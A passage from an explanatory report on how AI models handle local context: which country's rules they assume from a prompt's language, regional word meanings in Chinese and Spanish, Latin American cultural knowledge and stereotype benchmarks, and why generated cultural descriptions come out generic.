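| Helpful | Chinese | 1% | 45% | 0% | 10% | 44% |
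| Single answer | English | 75% | 1% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| Single answer | Chinese | 2% | 53% | 1% | 0% | 43% |

When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of the responses to English prompts assumed US rules and 53.3% of the responses to Chinese prompts assumed China's. Without a system prompt, over 70% of the English responses compared several countries or stayed general, and only about a quarter assumed the United States. The 74.5% figure therefore shows which country a model picks when it has to pick one, and overstates how often an ordinary user would encounter the problem. The requirement made little difference in Chinese, because many responses satisfied it by giving one general explanation.

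The developers' nationality does not explain the pattern. When Chinese-developed models had to give a single answer in English, 81.1% of their responses used US rules, compared with 69.6% for the American models. All seven models were more likely to assume China in Chinese and the United States in English, but to different degrees. Across the three conditions combined, GPT-5.4 assumed US rules in 25% of its English responses and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%.

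Wang and Suresh suggest that phrases such as "income tax" often appear near the names of US institutions in English text, and that human feedback may strengthen the association. Their experiment could not test either idea. Translation changes the wording as well as the language, and companies may add hidden instructions to models they run themselves. Some of the prompts also seem to hint at a country. Two of the English ones use the American spelling "labor", and the Chinese one on administrative appeals uses *xíngzhèng fùyì*, the name of a procedure in mainland Chinese law.

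One annotator labelled all the responses. A second person checked 150 of them and agreed on 83.3%, which is good enough for differences this large. The prompts are a bigger limitation because they are bare phrases with no personal situation or follow-up, and real users often reveal more.

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate with real questions. It tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on English questions that people had put to chatbots, mostly about money, health, morals and security. When the question gave no sign of the country, about 9% of the answers took a US perspective. This rate includes questions where the country hardly matters, such as which foods are high in protein, so it does not contradict the higher rates for public rules. The true rate may be higher, because the model that judged the answers, GPT-5.4-mini, missed about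 a quarter of the faults that human annotators had found in a sample.

Web search did not solve the problem. With search on, the rate rose to about 13%. Only Gemini improved significantly, and the statistical test could detect only improvements, so it could not show whether the other two models got worse. Searching for an underspecified question may return more American pages.

### Why Spanish is a weaker clue than Chinese

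Wang and Suresh did not test Spanish, but they name it among the languages to try next. Their Chinese prompts used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia. Mainland China has far more people than the other two, so a model that assumes its rules apply will be right for most people who write this way. That makes the assumption reasonable, though it will be wrong for a Chinese student in Germany.

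Mexico has more native Spanish speakers than any other country, but only roughly a quarter of the total, so a model that assumed they all lived there would be wrong about three out of four of them. Tens of millions of people in the United States also speak Spanish at home, and they may need American rules explained in Spanish.

Bayes' rule shows why the language barely helps a model tell these countries apart. Seeing that a question is in Spanish multiplies the odds of Mexico against Guatemala by P(Spanish | Mexico) / P(Spanish | Guatemala). People in both countries mostly write to chatbots in Spanish, so this ratio is close to one and the odds barely change.

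SAT is the acronym of the national tax authorities in Mexico and Guatemala (in Guatemala, the Superintendencia de Administración Tributaria) and of the municipal tax office in Lima. The question *¿Cómo saco una cita en el SAT?* ("How do I get an appointment at the SAT?") is clearly not about the American exam, but it could refer to any of these offices. A fluent explanation of Mexico's appointment system might send someone in Lima to the wrong website, and that mistake would be harder to spot than an answer about the exam.

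Nobody yet knows which country models would assume if the prompts were in Spanish. It might be Spain, because its web addresses are the most common in Common Crawl among Spanish-speaking countries, or Mexico, because of its population. The models might also give general answers more often, as they did in English. Wang and Suresh have published all 60 prompts, so a Spanish version would take little work to run.

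### Asking where the user is

When a question depends on local rules but names no place, Wang and Suresh recommend that the system explain that the rules vary and ask for the location. If it has to answer first, it should briefly compare a few countries or begin by stating whose rules it is describing. A comparison works badly in Spanish because there are some twenty countries to cover. A first line such as "These are the rules in Mexico" adds only a few words and lets a Guatemalan see immediately that the answer is for the wrong country.

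Too many questions would make a chatbot tiresome. Wang and Suresh acknowledge this, and add that newcomers to a country, who may not know its official terms, could find such questions a burden. A simple rule expresses the trade-off. If p is the probability that the model has guessed the right place, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong answer > cost of a question

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as an extra question, the model should ask whenever p is below 90%, so it should ask in the SAT example, where p is 72%. Missing a tax deadline would be far more than ten times as bad as an extra question, while getting a typical post office's opening hours wrong would be less bad. Wang and Suresh have not tested their remedy on models or with users.

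Telling a model the location solves the problem only if the model also knows the local rules. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems from Reddit and removed anything that revealed where they had happened. They put each problem to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times, set in Los Angeles, then London, then Sydney. Lawyers compared the models' summaries of the law with the legal texts. Error rates differed significantly between the cities, although all three are large and English-speaking.

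In one case, a model had to explain what happens in Sydney when a defendant flees before the final court date. It cited a section as giving the court power to issue an arrest warrant, but that section is about offenders who challenge the loss of their parole. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that the summaries that varied most between attempts were the most likely to be wrong, which makes variation a useful warning sign. The models date from late 2024, so the error rates have probably changed since.

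### Local words that models notice but misread

Ordinary words can have local meanings too. When an American judge, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", the answer mentioned only the sled. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) notes that the word also means a stocking cap in some regions. In Spanish, *guagua* means "bus" in Havana and "baby" in Santiago de Chile.

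The most detailed test of such words is *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,607 multiple-choice questions in Chinese from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. Native speakers from each region wrote the questions, and three linguists checked them. In one question, somebody remembers enjoying a cup of *tī qiú* at the coffee shop as a child. The words literally mean "kick a ball", but in Malaysia and Singapore they can also mean Milo, a chocolate malt drink. The model has to pick out the reply that misunderstands the speaker, which scolds them for playing football in a coffee shop.

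Some questions have more than one correct option, and a model gets credit only if it picks all the correct options and no others. Zheng and colleagues tested eleven models, all older or smaller than the leading models of December 2026.

| Region | Average of the models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 81.9% (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 83.4% |
| Mainland China | 58.1% | 81.0% (GPT-5.1) | 85.6% |
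| Malaysia | 54.2% | 73.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 78.1% |
| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 80.8% (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 81.5% |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 57.7% (GPT-5.1) | 79.5% |

The models' average for Taiwan was 29.4 points above their average for Singapore, while people's scores in the two regions differed by 3.9 points. The averages include some very weak models, such as Gemma 7B, which got 7.1% on mainland China. The best model came within five points of people's scores everywhere except Singapore, where it fell almost 22 points short. So Hong Kong's low average mostly reflects differences between models, but Singapore was hard for all of them.

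GLM-4-32B, a Chinese model, appears to misread local terms from Singapore rather than ignore them. Zheng and colleagues, who report results mainly for this model, measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each token as it processes a text. They left out Hong Kong because its questions are largely in Cantonese. Singaporean terms received the most attention in the model's final layer, yet the model gave correct answers to Singaporean questions an average probability of only 0.075, compared with 0.341 for Taiwanese questions. When it got a Singaporean question wrong, it could explain the local terms correctly only 40% of the time. Attention weights are indirect evidence of what a model does with a word, but the explanations also suggest that it misread the terms.

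The model had a different difficulty with the questions from mainland China, which contained nearly three local terms each on average. It explained about half of the terms correctly even when its answer was wrong, so it seems to have interpreted individual expressions without combining them. Other errors involved no unusual vocabulary. For example, a conversation about a medical appointment in Hong Kong required knowledge of waiting times in public and private hospitals.

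GLM-4-32B was also far too confident. On the Singaporean questions, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. This matters if the remedy is to ask the user, because the rule for when to ask relies on the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. If the model assigns a high probability to the wrong meaning, it will answer when it should have asked.

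Zheng and colleagues then prompted five of the models to answer as an expert. Accuracy rose in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and region. Gains averaged 3.8 to 3.9 points for Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore, 2.8 for Taiwan and 1.1 for mainland China. Instructions to reason step by step about the local terms helped in only 14 combinations and sometimes made the answers much worse. The models apparently had some knowledge they weren't using, although a prompt can also raise scores by changing how a model formats its answers or which options it tends to pick. Singapore's gain was small compared with the 48-point gap there between the average model and people.

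Two of the models target Southeast Asia, but they had no clear advantage there. SEA-LION-27B, from Singapore's national programme, scored 36.9% on Singapore, behind GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4-32B. The smaller SeaLLMs-v3-7B scored 30.3%, about twice the 14.4% of Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size. But its lead over Llama was even larger on mainland China, at 57.7% against 23.8%, so the lead probably comes more from better Chinese overall than from knowledge of Singapore.

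## What models know about Latin American culture, and which stereotypes they repeat

A model can know the Chilean word for a car and still know little about Chile's food, festivals, novels or folk healers. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, by Yannis Karmim, Renato Pino and colleagues, describes LatamQA, a test of this cultural knowledge. Another test, SESGO (Spanish for "bias"), measures how readily models rely on local prejudices.

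### Building a test from Wikipedia

Karmim and colleagues started from the Wikipedia category for each country's culture, such as "Cultura de Chile", and used a program to follow its subcategories down as many as five levels. A sociologist removed irrelevant branches, such as those on the Spanish language in general and the alumni of a particular school. That left 154,000 articles. The team labelled 500 by hand and trained a classifier on them, which sorted the rest by cultural relevance. For example, it had to distinguish an article about a football club's anthem and rivalries from a list of the club's transfers.

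A language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then wrote questions and answers based on the articles. It also wrote three wrong options for each question, with instructions to make them plausible and similar in length to the right answer. Two experts scored 100 questions for cultural relevance and rejected two. The articles supported all 100 answers checked.

The finished test has 23,499 questions on 20 countries, in Spanish or Portuguese, with machine translations into English. (The preprint's abstract gives a count of over 26,000, while the version published in March 2026 gives about 23,000 and reaches the same conclusions.) One question is about the role of the *machi* in Mapuche culture, and the right answer is a healer who also has religious and social functions. Another is about the day of the month when people in Argentina and its neighbours traditionally eat *ñoquis*, which is the 29th.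 A third is about the Mexican state where the *memela*, a kind of maize cake, is a traditional dish, and the expected answer is Puebla.

### Scores for Latin America and Spain

Karmim and colleagues built a similar set of questions about Spain for comparison. The table shows the percentage of questions that eight general-purpose models answered correctly. "Latin America" here means the region's Spanish-speaking countries.

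| Model | Latin America, in Spanish | Latin America, in English | Spain, in Spanish | Spain, in English | Brazil, in Portuguese | Brazil, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-large | 85.4 | 81.8 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 84.3 | 83.0 |
| Mistral-medium | 83.9 | 80.5 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 82.6 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.5 | 78.2 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| Mistral-small | 78.5 | 76.1 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 |
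| Qwen3-430B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 71.6 | 70.9 | 81.0 | 76.1 | 69.6 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 69.2 | 64.5 | 76.0 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.8 | 67.5 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 62.1 |

All eight models did better on questions about Spain than on questions about Latin America. When the questions were in Spanish, the gap ranged from 2.2 points for Mistral-large to 10.3 for Qwen2.5-14B. The gap remained when the questions were in English, so a preference for Peninsular Spanish wording cannot explain it.

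Karmim and colleagues also conclude that models always do better in the local language. That is true for Spanish-speaking Latin America, where all eight models scored 0.7 to 4.7 points higher in Spanish than in English. But Llama did better in English on both Brazil and Spain, and Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 did slightly better in English on Brazil. Machine translation errors could also have lowered the English scores.

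### Whether the questions on Spain were easier

A model can score higher on Spain because it knows more about Spain or because the questions are easier. Karmim and colleagues did not match the two sets of questions for difficulty, and they collected them differently. Spain has so many articles that the program followed its categories down only three levels instead of five. Articles near the top of a category tree tend to cover broader and better-known subjects, which may have made the Spanish set easier. The Spanish set also has a larger share of questions about food and drink. The study does not include scores from people in each country, which would help show whether the Spanish questions are easier.

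Wikipedia covers the region unevenly. Mexico, Argentina and Chile account for about half of the Spanish-language questions on Latin America, while Honduras has only 180, so the regional average barely reflects how well models do on Honduras. Comparing countries is also risky, because if a country has few articles, they may mostly cover its most famous subjects. Models also learn from Wikipedia during pretraining, so a test drawn from it probably makes their knowledge look broader than it is.

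Some questions are flawed. Oaxaca is at least as well known for its *memelas* as Puebla, so if Oaxaca was among the options, a model that chose it would lose a mark for a reasonable answer. Another question is about the origin of *cumbia* "according to the article", but the model isn't given the article. Such flaws could explain part of the small gaps between high scores.

Between the small and large Mistral models, the error rate fell from 21.5% to 14.6% on Latin America but only from 15.7% to 12.4% on Spain, so the gap narrowed. Larger models generally get more rare facts right, so this pattern would appear if facts about Latin America were scarcer in the training text, or if the Latin American questions were about more obscure subjects.

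None of the eight models is among the strongest available in December 2026. The Mistral results suggest that the gap may be smaller in newer models, but size alone does not guarantee a small gap. Kimi-K2-thinking, one of the largest models in the study, scored 9.4 points lower on Latin America than on Spain.

### The same questions in Spain and Mexico

*BLEND* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of unequal questions by using the same 500 questions for 16 countries and regions, including Spain and Mexico. The questions concern everyday life, such as school meals, weekend activities and popular sports, much of which Wikipedia does not record. Usually five people from each country or region answered each question in a few words. A model's answer counted as correct if it contained any of theirs.

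On questions in Spanish, the 17 models scored almost the same for Spain and Mexico, averaging 69.4% and 69.1%. Ten did better on Spain and seven on Mexico. GPT-4, the best model, scored 79.0% on Spain and 77.5% on Mexico. Myung and colleagues report a gap of 4.35 points for GPT-4 in their text, but their full results show a gap of only 1.55.

Even identical questions can be easier for models to answer about one country than another. When Myung and colleagues asked about street food, all five Mexicans mentioned tacos, while only two people in Spain gave the most common answer there, churros. Mexicans also gave more different answers on average, 4.41 per question compared with 3.89 in Spain, which gave the models more chances to match one.

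The automatic marking, however, seems to have been harsher on Mexico. People from each country rechecked 120 of GPT-4's answers that the software had marked wrong. They gave full credit for answers that suited people in their country generally and half credit for those that suited only some. The answers about Mexico earned 69% of the available credit, and those about Spain earned 39%. If all the answers marked wrong deserved credit at these rates, GPT-4's scores would rise to about 93% for Mexico and 87% for Spain, putting Mexico ahead. The Mexican judges may have been more lenient, but Spain's lead of 1.55 points is too small to rely on.

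In BLEnD's English multiple-choice version, which took its wrong options mainly from other countries' answers, 15 of the 16 models scored higher on Spain than on Mexico. The averages were 79.6% for Spain and 76.6% for Mexico. Together with the LatamQA results, these scores make it likely that models know somewhat more about Spain. The evidence for a large gap is weak, and BLEnD covers no Latin American country other than Mexico.

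### Recognising a fact and volunteering it

Choosing among four options is easier than supplying an answer. On BLEnD's questions about Mexico, asked in English, GPT-4 got 63.2% right when it had to supply the answer and 88.0% when it could choose. Myung and colleagues dropped questions without a clear answer from the multiple-choice version, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference of 25 points.

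Part of the advantage comes from guessing, since random picks among four options would score 25%. Kawasaki corrected word-list scores for luck, and the same correction here turns a score s into (s − 0.25) / 0.75. On LatamQA's questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America, the correction lowers Mistral-large's score from 85.4% to 80.5%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 81.5% to 75.3% and Llama 3.1-8B's from 69.2% to 58.9%. The true figures may be lower still, because a model can often rule out a wrong option even when it can't identify the right one. Karmim and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions can't adequately capture cultural knowledge. They also note that having one model write all the questions may have favoured some of the models they tested.

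Even after a generous allowance for these problems, the better models recognise most of the facts in the test. A lack of knowledge therefore does not fully explain why one of them might describe Chilean culture in generalities. The model may be able to pick out the right description of a *machi* but never mention one unless asked.

A model may also repeat the few facts it associates most strongly with a place. Among GPT-4's 120 supposedly wrong answers for each country in BLEnD, the judges found 7 stereotyped ones for Mexico and 58 for Ethiopia. For Ethiopia, it answered most food questions with *injera*, the national flatbread. Such answers are mostly just unhelpful, but stereotypes about people can do more harm.

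### How an unanswerable question exposes a stereotype

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), developed by researchers in the United States, tests for stereotypes indirectly. Most chatbots would refuse to agree if asked outright whether, for example, Indigenous people are ungrateful. The researchers instead described a situation involving two people from different groups, left out the information needed to answer a question about them, and offered "unknown" as one of three options. A model that chooses one of the people anyway has to base its choice on something other than the facts.

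The stereotypes in BBQ are American, and many do not apply in other countries. Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to Spain in *EsBBQ and CaBBQ*, using a public survey about prejudice there. They could keep both the stereotype and its target in 28 of the 29 question templates on gender, but in only 6 of 25 on nationality and 4 of 30 on race.

*SESGO* (Robles, Bernal and colleagues, 2025) did the same for Latin America, with 4,156 prompts in Spanish. BBQ supplied most of the material on gender, about half on class and rather less than half on race. Robles and colleagues wrote all 1,344 prompts about national origin themselves, drawing on 35 hostile claims about migrants that recur on social media. Americans often see Latin American migrants as a single group, but in Colombia and Peru the targets are often Venezuelans, whom people accuse of taking jobs or committing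 crimes. Many of the prompts on other topics use sayings, such as *Indio comido, indio ido* ("Indigenous person fed, Indigenous person gone"), which portrays Indigenous people as ungrateful.

In an invented example, an Indigenous guest and a white guest have lunch at a neighbour's house. Afterwards the neighbour complains that one of them left without saying thank you, and quotes such a saying. The model is then asked which guest was ungrateful. The story does not contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". If it chooses the Indigenous guest, it has treated the saying as evidence.

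One such answer could be an accident, so SESGO also asks favourably worded questions, such as which guest thanked the host. A model that tends to name the Indigenous guest regardless of the question will do so here too, while a model that follows the stereotype will switch to the white guest. A second version of the story supplies the missing fact, such as that the white guest slipped out while the Indigenous guest stayed to wash the dishes. The correct answer to the first question is then "the white guest", and a model that still names the Indigenous guest may be following the stereotype despite the facts in the story.

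### Results by model and type of stereotype

Robles and colleagues combined two measures into a bias score. Accuracy (acc) is the share of correct answers. F(Target) is the share of all answers that are wrong and follow the stereotype, and F(Other) is the share that are wrong and go against it. The score is

bias = ± √[(1 − acc)² + (F(Target) − F(Other))²]

A perfect model scores zero. A positive score means the errors mostly follow the stereotype, and a negative score means they mostly go against it.

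The table shows the results for questions that lack the necessary information. The last two columns come from runs at a temperature of 0.75, and the final one is calculated from the published accuracy and error rates. (The captions of the two tables of category scores in SESGO are the wrong way round, as a comparison with its appendix shows.)

| Model | Gender | Race | Class | National origin | Chose "unknown" | Errors that followed the stereotype |
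|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.530 | 0.602 | 0.993 | 32% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncensored | 0.390 | 0.524 | 0.595 | 0.907 | 38% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.206 | −0.085 | 0.200 | 0.431 | 77% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.069 | 0.514 | 81% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.285 | 90% | 70% |
| DeepSeek R1, 7B version | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.087 | −0.224 | 90% | 50% |

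A high bias score mainly means that a model answered when it should have chosen "unknown". Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 0.32 across all categories, and its rates of error for and against the stereotype differed by 0.139. Its score is therefore √(0.68² + 0.139²), or 0.694, and would have been 0.68 even if the two kinds of error had been equally common. About three in five of its errors followed the stereotype and the rest went against it, so the model does lean toward stereotypes, but less than its score suggests.

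Every model's largest scores were on national origin. Llama scored 0.993, which implies that it named one of the two people in at least 70% of these questions. GPT-4o mini almost always withheld judgement on gender, race and class, but it must have named someone in at least 36% of the questions on national origin. Robles and colleagues suggest that training against American stereotypes does little to protect against Latin American ones.

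Their explanation fits the results for national origin but not those for race. More than half the prompts on race were new and used Latin American material, yet GPT-4o mini chose "unknown" at least 95% of the time in that category, so unfamiliar sayings alone did not mislead it. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race in any setting but less careful about Venezuelans. The prompts based on social media posts may also differ in other ways, such as hinting more strongly at an answer.

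When the prompts supplied the missing fact, accuracy ranged from 74% for DeepSeek R1 to 93% for GPT-4o mini, and no model's errors leaned much in either direction. DeepSeek R1 was one of the two best models at choosing "unknown" when the prompts left the fact out. It may have chosen "unknown" too often when the fact was supplied, but the published scores do not separate that mistake from naming the wrong person.

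Changing the temperature between 0.1 and 1 made little difference to most of the models, so the bias does not come from random choices of words. The test was artificial, however, because Robles and colleagues told the models to pick an option without explaining it, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use could say that the story does not reveal who was ungrateful. Some prompts also reflect Colombia more than Latin America as a whole, such as those that use surnames historically common among Black Colombians. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and three of them have only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

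### Whether bias reductions in English carry over to Spanish

Robles and colleagues conclude that methods for reducing bias in English do not transfer effectively to Spanish. They tested this with BBQ questions that make sense in both the United States and Latin America, in the original English and in Spanish translation. The table shows each model's bias score and how often it correctly chose "unknown" when information was missing.

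| Model | "Unknown" in English | "Unknown" in Spanish | Bias score in English | Bias score in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.8% | 44.9% | 0.369 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncensored | 71.1% | 52.3% | 0.313 | 0.509 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.9% | 83.3% | 0.132 | 0.182 |
| DeepSeek R1, 7B version | 98.0% | 95.8% | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.5% | 97.6% | 0.049 | 0.033 |
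| GPT-4o mini | 93.8% | 97.0% | 0.081 | 0.042 |

Four of the six models did worse in Spanish than in English (Robles and colleagues count three), but only the two versions of Llama did much worse. The other two, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did slightly better. When the prompts supplied the missing fact, all six models did better in Spanish. Caution about familiar stereotypes therefore carried over to Spanish in some models and only partly in others. The experiment cannot show which training methods were responsible, because it did not compare the models before and after any of them.

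All six models had higher bias scores on the full set of prompts than on the translated questions. GPT-4o mini's score, for example, rose from 0.042 to 0.196. Robles and colleagues attribute the increase to culturally specific stereotypes and expressions. But nearly all of GPT-4o mini's increase comes from national origin, a category the translated questions leave out. A developer who tested this model only with translated American questions would have missed its main weakness.

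More regional text would not necessarily remove this weakness. A model can learn local words and customs from Colombian and Peruvian posts, but it can also learn prejudices about Venezuelans. More capable models do not necessarily rely less on stereotypes, either. In their tests for Spain, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues found that models that answered more questions correctly often relied more on social biases.

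## Why descriptions of a culture come out generic

Engineers at CENIA, the Chilean centre behind Latam-GPT, tested ChatGPT by asking it for "the most recent relevant books and novels from Chile". It listed little besides titles by Pablo Neruda, according to Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region* (around mid-2025). Carlos Aspillaga, a computer scientist on the project, said some of the books did not exist.

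Neruda was a poet who died in 1973, so he is a poor answer to a request for recent novels. Someone who follows Chilean fiction might have named Alejandro Zambra or Nona Fernández. By the time of the article, the major chatbots also mentioned Gabriela Mistral, who died in 1957, and José Donoso, who died in 1996, so their answers were more varied but still not recent. Context doesn't name the version of ChatGPT that failed. One exchange proves little, but larger studies have found similar faults.

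### Generic, stereotyped and false descriptions

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people in India stories that GPT-4 had written about their home regions, and sorted the readers' complaints. Some passages were generic. One story mentioned "Kolkata fish curry" instead of a particular dish, and another called decorative floor art *rangoli*, a word known all over India, instead of *alpana*, the word people use in Kolkata. Other passages were stereotyped, which can happen even when every detail is accurate. A reader from Amritsar complained about a meal that combined *rajma chawal* and *sarson ka saag*, two famous dishes of the region that people don't usually eat together. Some passages were false, and one put a desert at the edge of Jodhpur. In the Chilean example, the Neruda titles were a stereotype and the invented books were false.

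Making a story more specific can also make it less accurate. If a model replaces "fish curry" with the name of a dish, it may name the wrong one. Bhagat and colleagues found signs of this in a larger study, in which 108 people from 71 places in India marked the faults in 540 stories by six models. Stories in the Indian languages with the least training data contained fewer local items, such as foods, clothes and rituals, than stories in English. They also contained fewer cultural inaccuracies (0.4 per story, compared with 0.8), although they had four times as many faults in total because of bad grammar and illogical plots.

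Overall, 88% of the stories had at least one fault, and the average was 5.4 faults per story. Only one person read each story, with instructions to look for faults, and there were no stories by human writers for comparison. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the 88% figure.

| Model | Faults per story | Local items per story | Local items misrepresented | How relatable (1 to 5) |
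|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro used the most local items and misrepresented the smallest share of them, so a model can be both specific and mostly right. Llama had slightly fewer faults, apparently because its stories were shorter. None of the six models is among the strongest as of December 2026.

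### How likely words make an unlikely description

A model can write a generic phrase even when most of its training text is specific. In an invented example, 35% of the texts about a Chilean family lunch say "a traditional stew", 30% say *cazuela*, 20% say *charquicán* and 15% say *porotos granados*. Nearly two thirds of the texts name a dish, but no single name is as common as the vague phrase, so the model picks the vague phrase, as with *coche* over *carro* and *auto*.

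Stereotypes can arise in a similar way when one detail is more common than its alternatives. Suppose that 60% of Chilean families do each of five things on the national holiday: eat empanadas, have a barbecue, dance the *cueca*, fly kites and drink *chicha*. If these habits were independent, the average family would do three of the five, and only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, would do all of them. A model that picks the more likely option each time would include all five, so a series of reasonable choices would produce an unusual family. Real habits tend to go together, so the true share would be higher than 8%, but the effect would remain.

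Fame and age have a similar effect on lists of books. People have written about Neruda for a century, but a novel from last year has had little time to gather reviews and essays. Models' training data also ends at a certain date, so they may have seen almost nothing about the newest books. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues, 2025) found a comparable pattern in music. When asked to choose songs for a playlist, six models leaned towards older songs, while 100 people in the United States preferred recent ones. Thin coverage in the training data could also explain invented titles, since a model that has seen few real titles can still produce words that sound like one.

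Preference training probably adds to the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier research in which raters tended to favour the answer to which a base model gave a higher probability, even when both answers were equally correct. A paragraph on Chile's wine, poets and mountains is familiar and offends nobody, so raters may well prefer it to one about an obscure local festival. Even a small set of examples can produce a stock story. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

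Drawing less likely words at random does little to fix generic descriptions. It might replace the empanadas with something that no Chilean eats on the holiday. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a study in which raising the temperature, the setting that makes less likely words more probable, was only weakly linked to how novel the text seemed and more strongly linked to incoherence.

More knowledge might not help much either. Bhagat and colleagues turned the errors in the Indian stories into separate questions, and the models answered 76.9% of them correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. The questions came from the stories of all six models, so some of a model's correct answers could be about facts that only another model had got wrong. Even so, the models probably made many of the errors despite knowing the relevant facts, especially in English.

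### The view from outside

One participant in the Indian study said of a story, "I would say the writer is not from India". Naming a country in a prompt can bring in an outsider's view. People in Mexico have little reason to mention the country when they write about lunch, but visitors usually do. In a hypothetical set of 100 texts about Mexican lunches, Mexicans wrote 80 and visitors wrote 20. If 10% of the Mexicans and 90% of the visitors named the country, 8 texts by Mexicans and 18 by visitors would contain the word "Mexico". Visitors would then have written 20% of all the texts but 69% of those that name Mexico, which are the texts that a prompt naming Mexico most resembles.

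In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) tested whether models write as outsiders. They asked five models to play a reporter interviewing local people in ten countries, using 400 prompts for each country. Another model, o4-mini, then judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. GPT-4o's reporter sounded like an outsider in 6.5% of the scripts set in the United States, 57.3% of those set in Mexico and 70.2% of those set in Cuba. For the other four models, which all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, the figures were 5% to 21% for the United States and 59% to 64% for Mexico.

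The interviews also covered different subjects. Words such as "inclusion" and "individualism" were typical of the American scripts, while "lantern" and "piety" were typical of those set in China. Some questions from an outsider's perspective are reasonable in this test, because a reporter interviewing a Mexican in English may well be a foreigner. That could explain part of the gap with the United States, but not why the scripts focus so heavily on tradition.

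*Cultural Authenticity* compares models' descriptions of nine countries, including Mexico and Brazil, with what people there consider important. Survey respondents answered an open-ended question about the most important artefacts, practices and other attributes of their culture. The researchers sorted these answers into eleven categories, such as cuisine, sport and religious rituals. They then gave 85 prompts about each country to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampled five answers to each prompt, and recorded which categories each answer mentioned.

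Each model's emphasis differed from people's in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.97 between any two models' errors. The researchers interpret this as a shared bias and suggest that it reflects a "tourist gaze", the sociologist John Urry's term for the attention that visitors pay to whatever is exotic or easy to consume.

The method alone could have produced most of that correlation. A category counted the same whether an answer gave it one word or five paragraphs. Many prompts also asked for "everything" the model knew, so a long answer could mention nearly every category. If all of a model's answers mentioned all eleven categories, each category would get about 9% of the mentions. In Mexico, buildings and other places made up 53% of people's answers and sport none, so such a model would be 44 points too low on places and 9 points too high on sport. All such models would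 have identical errors, whatever they wrote about each category.

The survey also fits poorly with the idea of a tourist gaze, because local people chose the same landmarks that tourists visit, such as the Colosseum and the temple of Borobudur. Buildings and places were the largest category in every country, averaging 45%. The study shows that the emphasis in the models' long answers is spread much more evenly than in people's answers, but InsideOut provides better evidence of an outsider's view.

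### Local names in a shared story

A story can contain many local words and still be generic. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to adapt a story to a country. The first is to put local names, foods and places into a story that would work anywhere. Mark buys a sandwich in Chicago in one version, Biren buys a samosa in Bangalore in another, and both return the extra change. The second is to let the country shape the plot. In the paper's example, a driver in Mumbai is almost home after a slow trip through traffic when he finds a passenger's bag and turns back.

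Even the order of events in a story can vary between cultures. Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fabula*, mention *kishōtenketsu*, a four-part structure common in Chinese, Japanese and Korean stories. Some of the writers who tried their AI writing tool objected to the assumption built into it that one story structure suits every culture.

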